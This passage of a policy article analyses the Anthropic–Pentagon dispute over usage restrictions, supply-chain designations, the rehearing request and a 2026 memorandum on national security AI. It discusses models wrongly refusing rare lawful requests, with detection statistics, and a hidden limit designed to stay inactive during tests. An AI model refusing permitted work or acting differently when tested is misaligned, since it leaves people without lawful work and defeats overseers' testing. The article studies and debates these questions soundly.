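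A few test prompts would reveal a broad refusal, such as a new model declining every request to plan an autonomous attack. Rare refusals are harder to catch. If a new model wrongly refused one in 2,000 lawful requests of some kind, a test with 1,000 such requests would miss the problem about 61% of the time, since (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. The Pentagon would need about 6,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. A deliberately hidden limit could be even harder to find, because its maker might design it to stay inactive during tests.

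This is a weakness, but every developer's models share it, and the government's evidence about Anthropic in particular was thin. One episode the majority relied on, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, did not involve Claude Gov. The government also argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" whatever its contract said. If so, signing the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk, yet Hegseth had offered to drop his threat if Anthropic signed.

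### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In the latest known step, the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026). Full-court rehearings are rare, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with Judge Lin's ruling may make one more likely.

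For now, the designation under the 2018 act stands, while Judge Lin has set aside the one under section 3252. In October, Steptoe said the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the ban broadly to contractors. The firm also thought the Pentagon might be exceeding its authority by suggesting that contractors could not use Anthropic's products on certain systems, even for work unrelated to a government contract.

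### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026, while the judges were considering the case, President Trump signed the memorandum on national security AI that ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The memorandum's most important passage for developers calls for contract clauses ensuring that no company can "materially modify" an AI system on which national security agencies rely.

Such a clause would change little for a model like Claude Gov, because the Pentagon already decides when to install a new version. It would also fit Google's reported terms, under which the government can ask for changes to the safety settings. It could conflict with OpenAI's "full discretion" if a new filter counts as a material modification, because OpenAI would then lose its freedom to respond when it discovers a misuse. If filters don't count, a new one could still block lawful work without warning.

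The memorandum is also in some tension with the government's argument in court. The government's lawyers said that contractual rights could not remove the risk that Anthropic would secretly alter its models, but the memorandum relies on contracts to control the same risk at other companies. Technical controls could make companies' promises not to do this more reliable. For example, a company could deliver every change as a signed file, and the Pentagon could test it and keep the old version ready. The contract should also give a company that finds a dangerous fault a quick way to get the government's consent to repair it.

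The clause restrains only the company. The company would not have modified anything if the Pentagon asked for looser safety settings or OLC adopted a looser reading of the law.

### Two worries about control

A company can limit an elected government without any public process. If it trains a refusal into a model or adds a filter in its cloud, a commander can't appeal the decision, and voters can't remove the person who made it. The danger would grow if every leading developer adopted the same limit, because the Pentagon could no longer avoid it by changing suppliers.

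Michael swore that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. That would be close to an operational veto, and a terrible arrangement during a missile attack. However, Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The two sides could have dealt with urgent cases by agreeing in advance on categories of exception, such as missile defence.

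The Pentagon could also replace the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, although officials allowed about six months to remove Claude. A supplier that the Pentagon can replace within months has much less power than Hegseth's talk of a veto suggests, but a unit that depends on the supplier's model today can't wait that long.

The opposite worry is that under an "any lawful use" contract, a looser OLC opinion also lets the military use the company's model in more ways. If the opinion is classified, the company probably can't read it, so it can't judge whether its model is helping with a lawful strike.

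Developers' limits would help less with this than their supporters might hope. Anthropic's two restrictions would not have prevented the killing of al-Awlaki or, as far as anyone knows, the boat strikes, because people ordered those attacks. They also would not stop the hypothetical program from recommending the smugglers' trucks to an officer. On a classified network, the Pentagon would be the first to decide whether an operation counted as "lethal autonomous warfare".

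The restrictions matter more for the few uses they name, particularly if Congress hasn't decided whether to permit them. A developer that declines to help gives Congress some time to decide and makes the disagreement public. The government can then buy from someone else, which leaves the military decision with elected leaders.

A designation changes that bargain by raising the cost of refusing. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million. The company estimated that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. Losses on that scale give a developer a strong reason to accept "any lawful use" even when it believes its model isn't ready, and the Pentagon may then hear fewer warnings about the models it buys.
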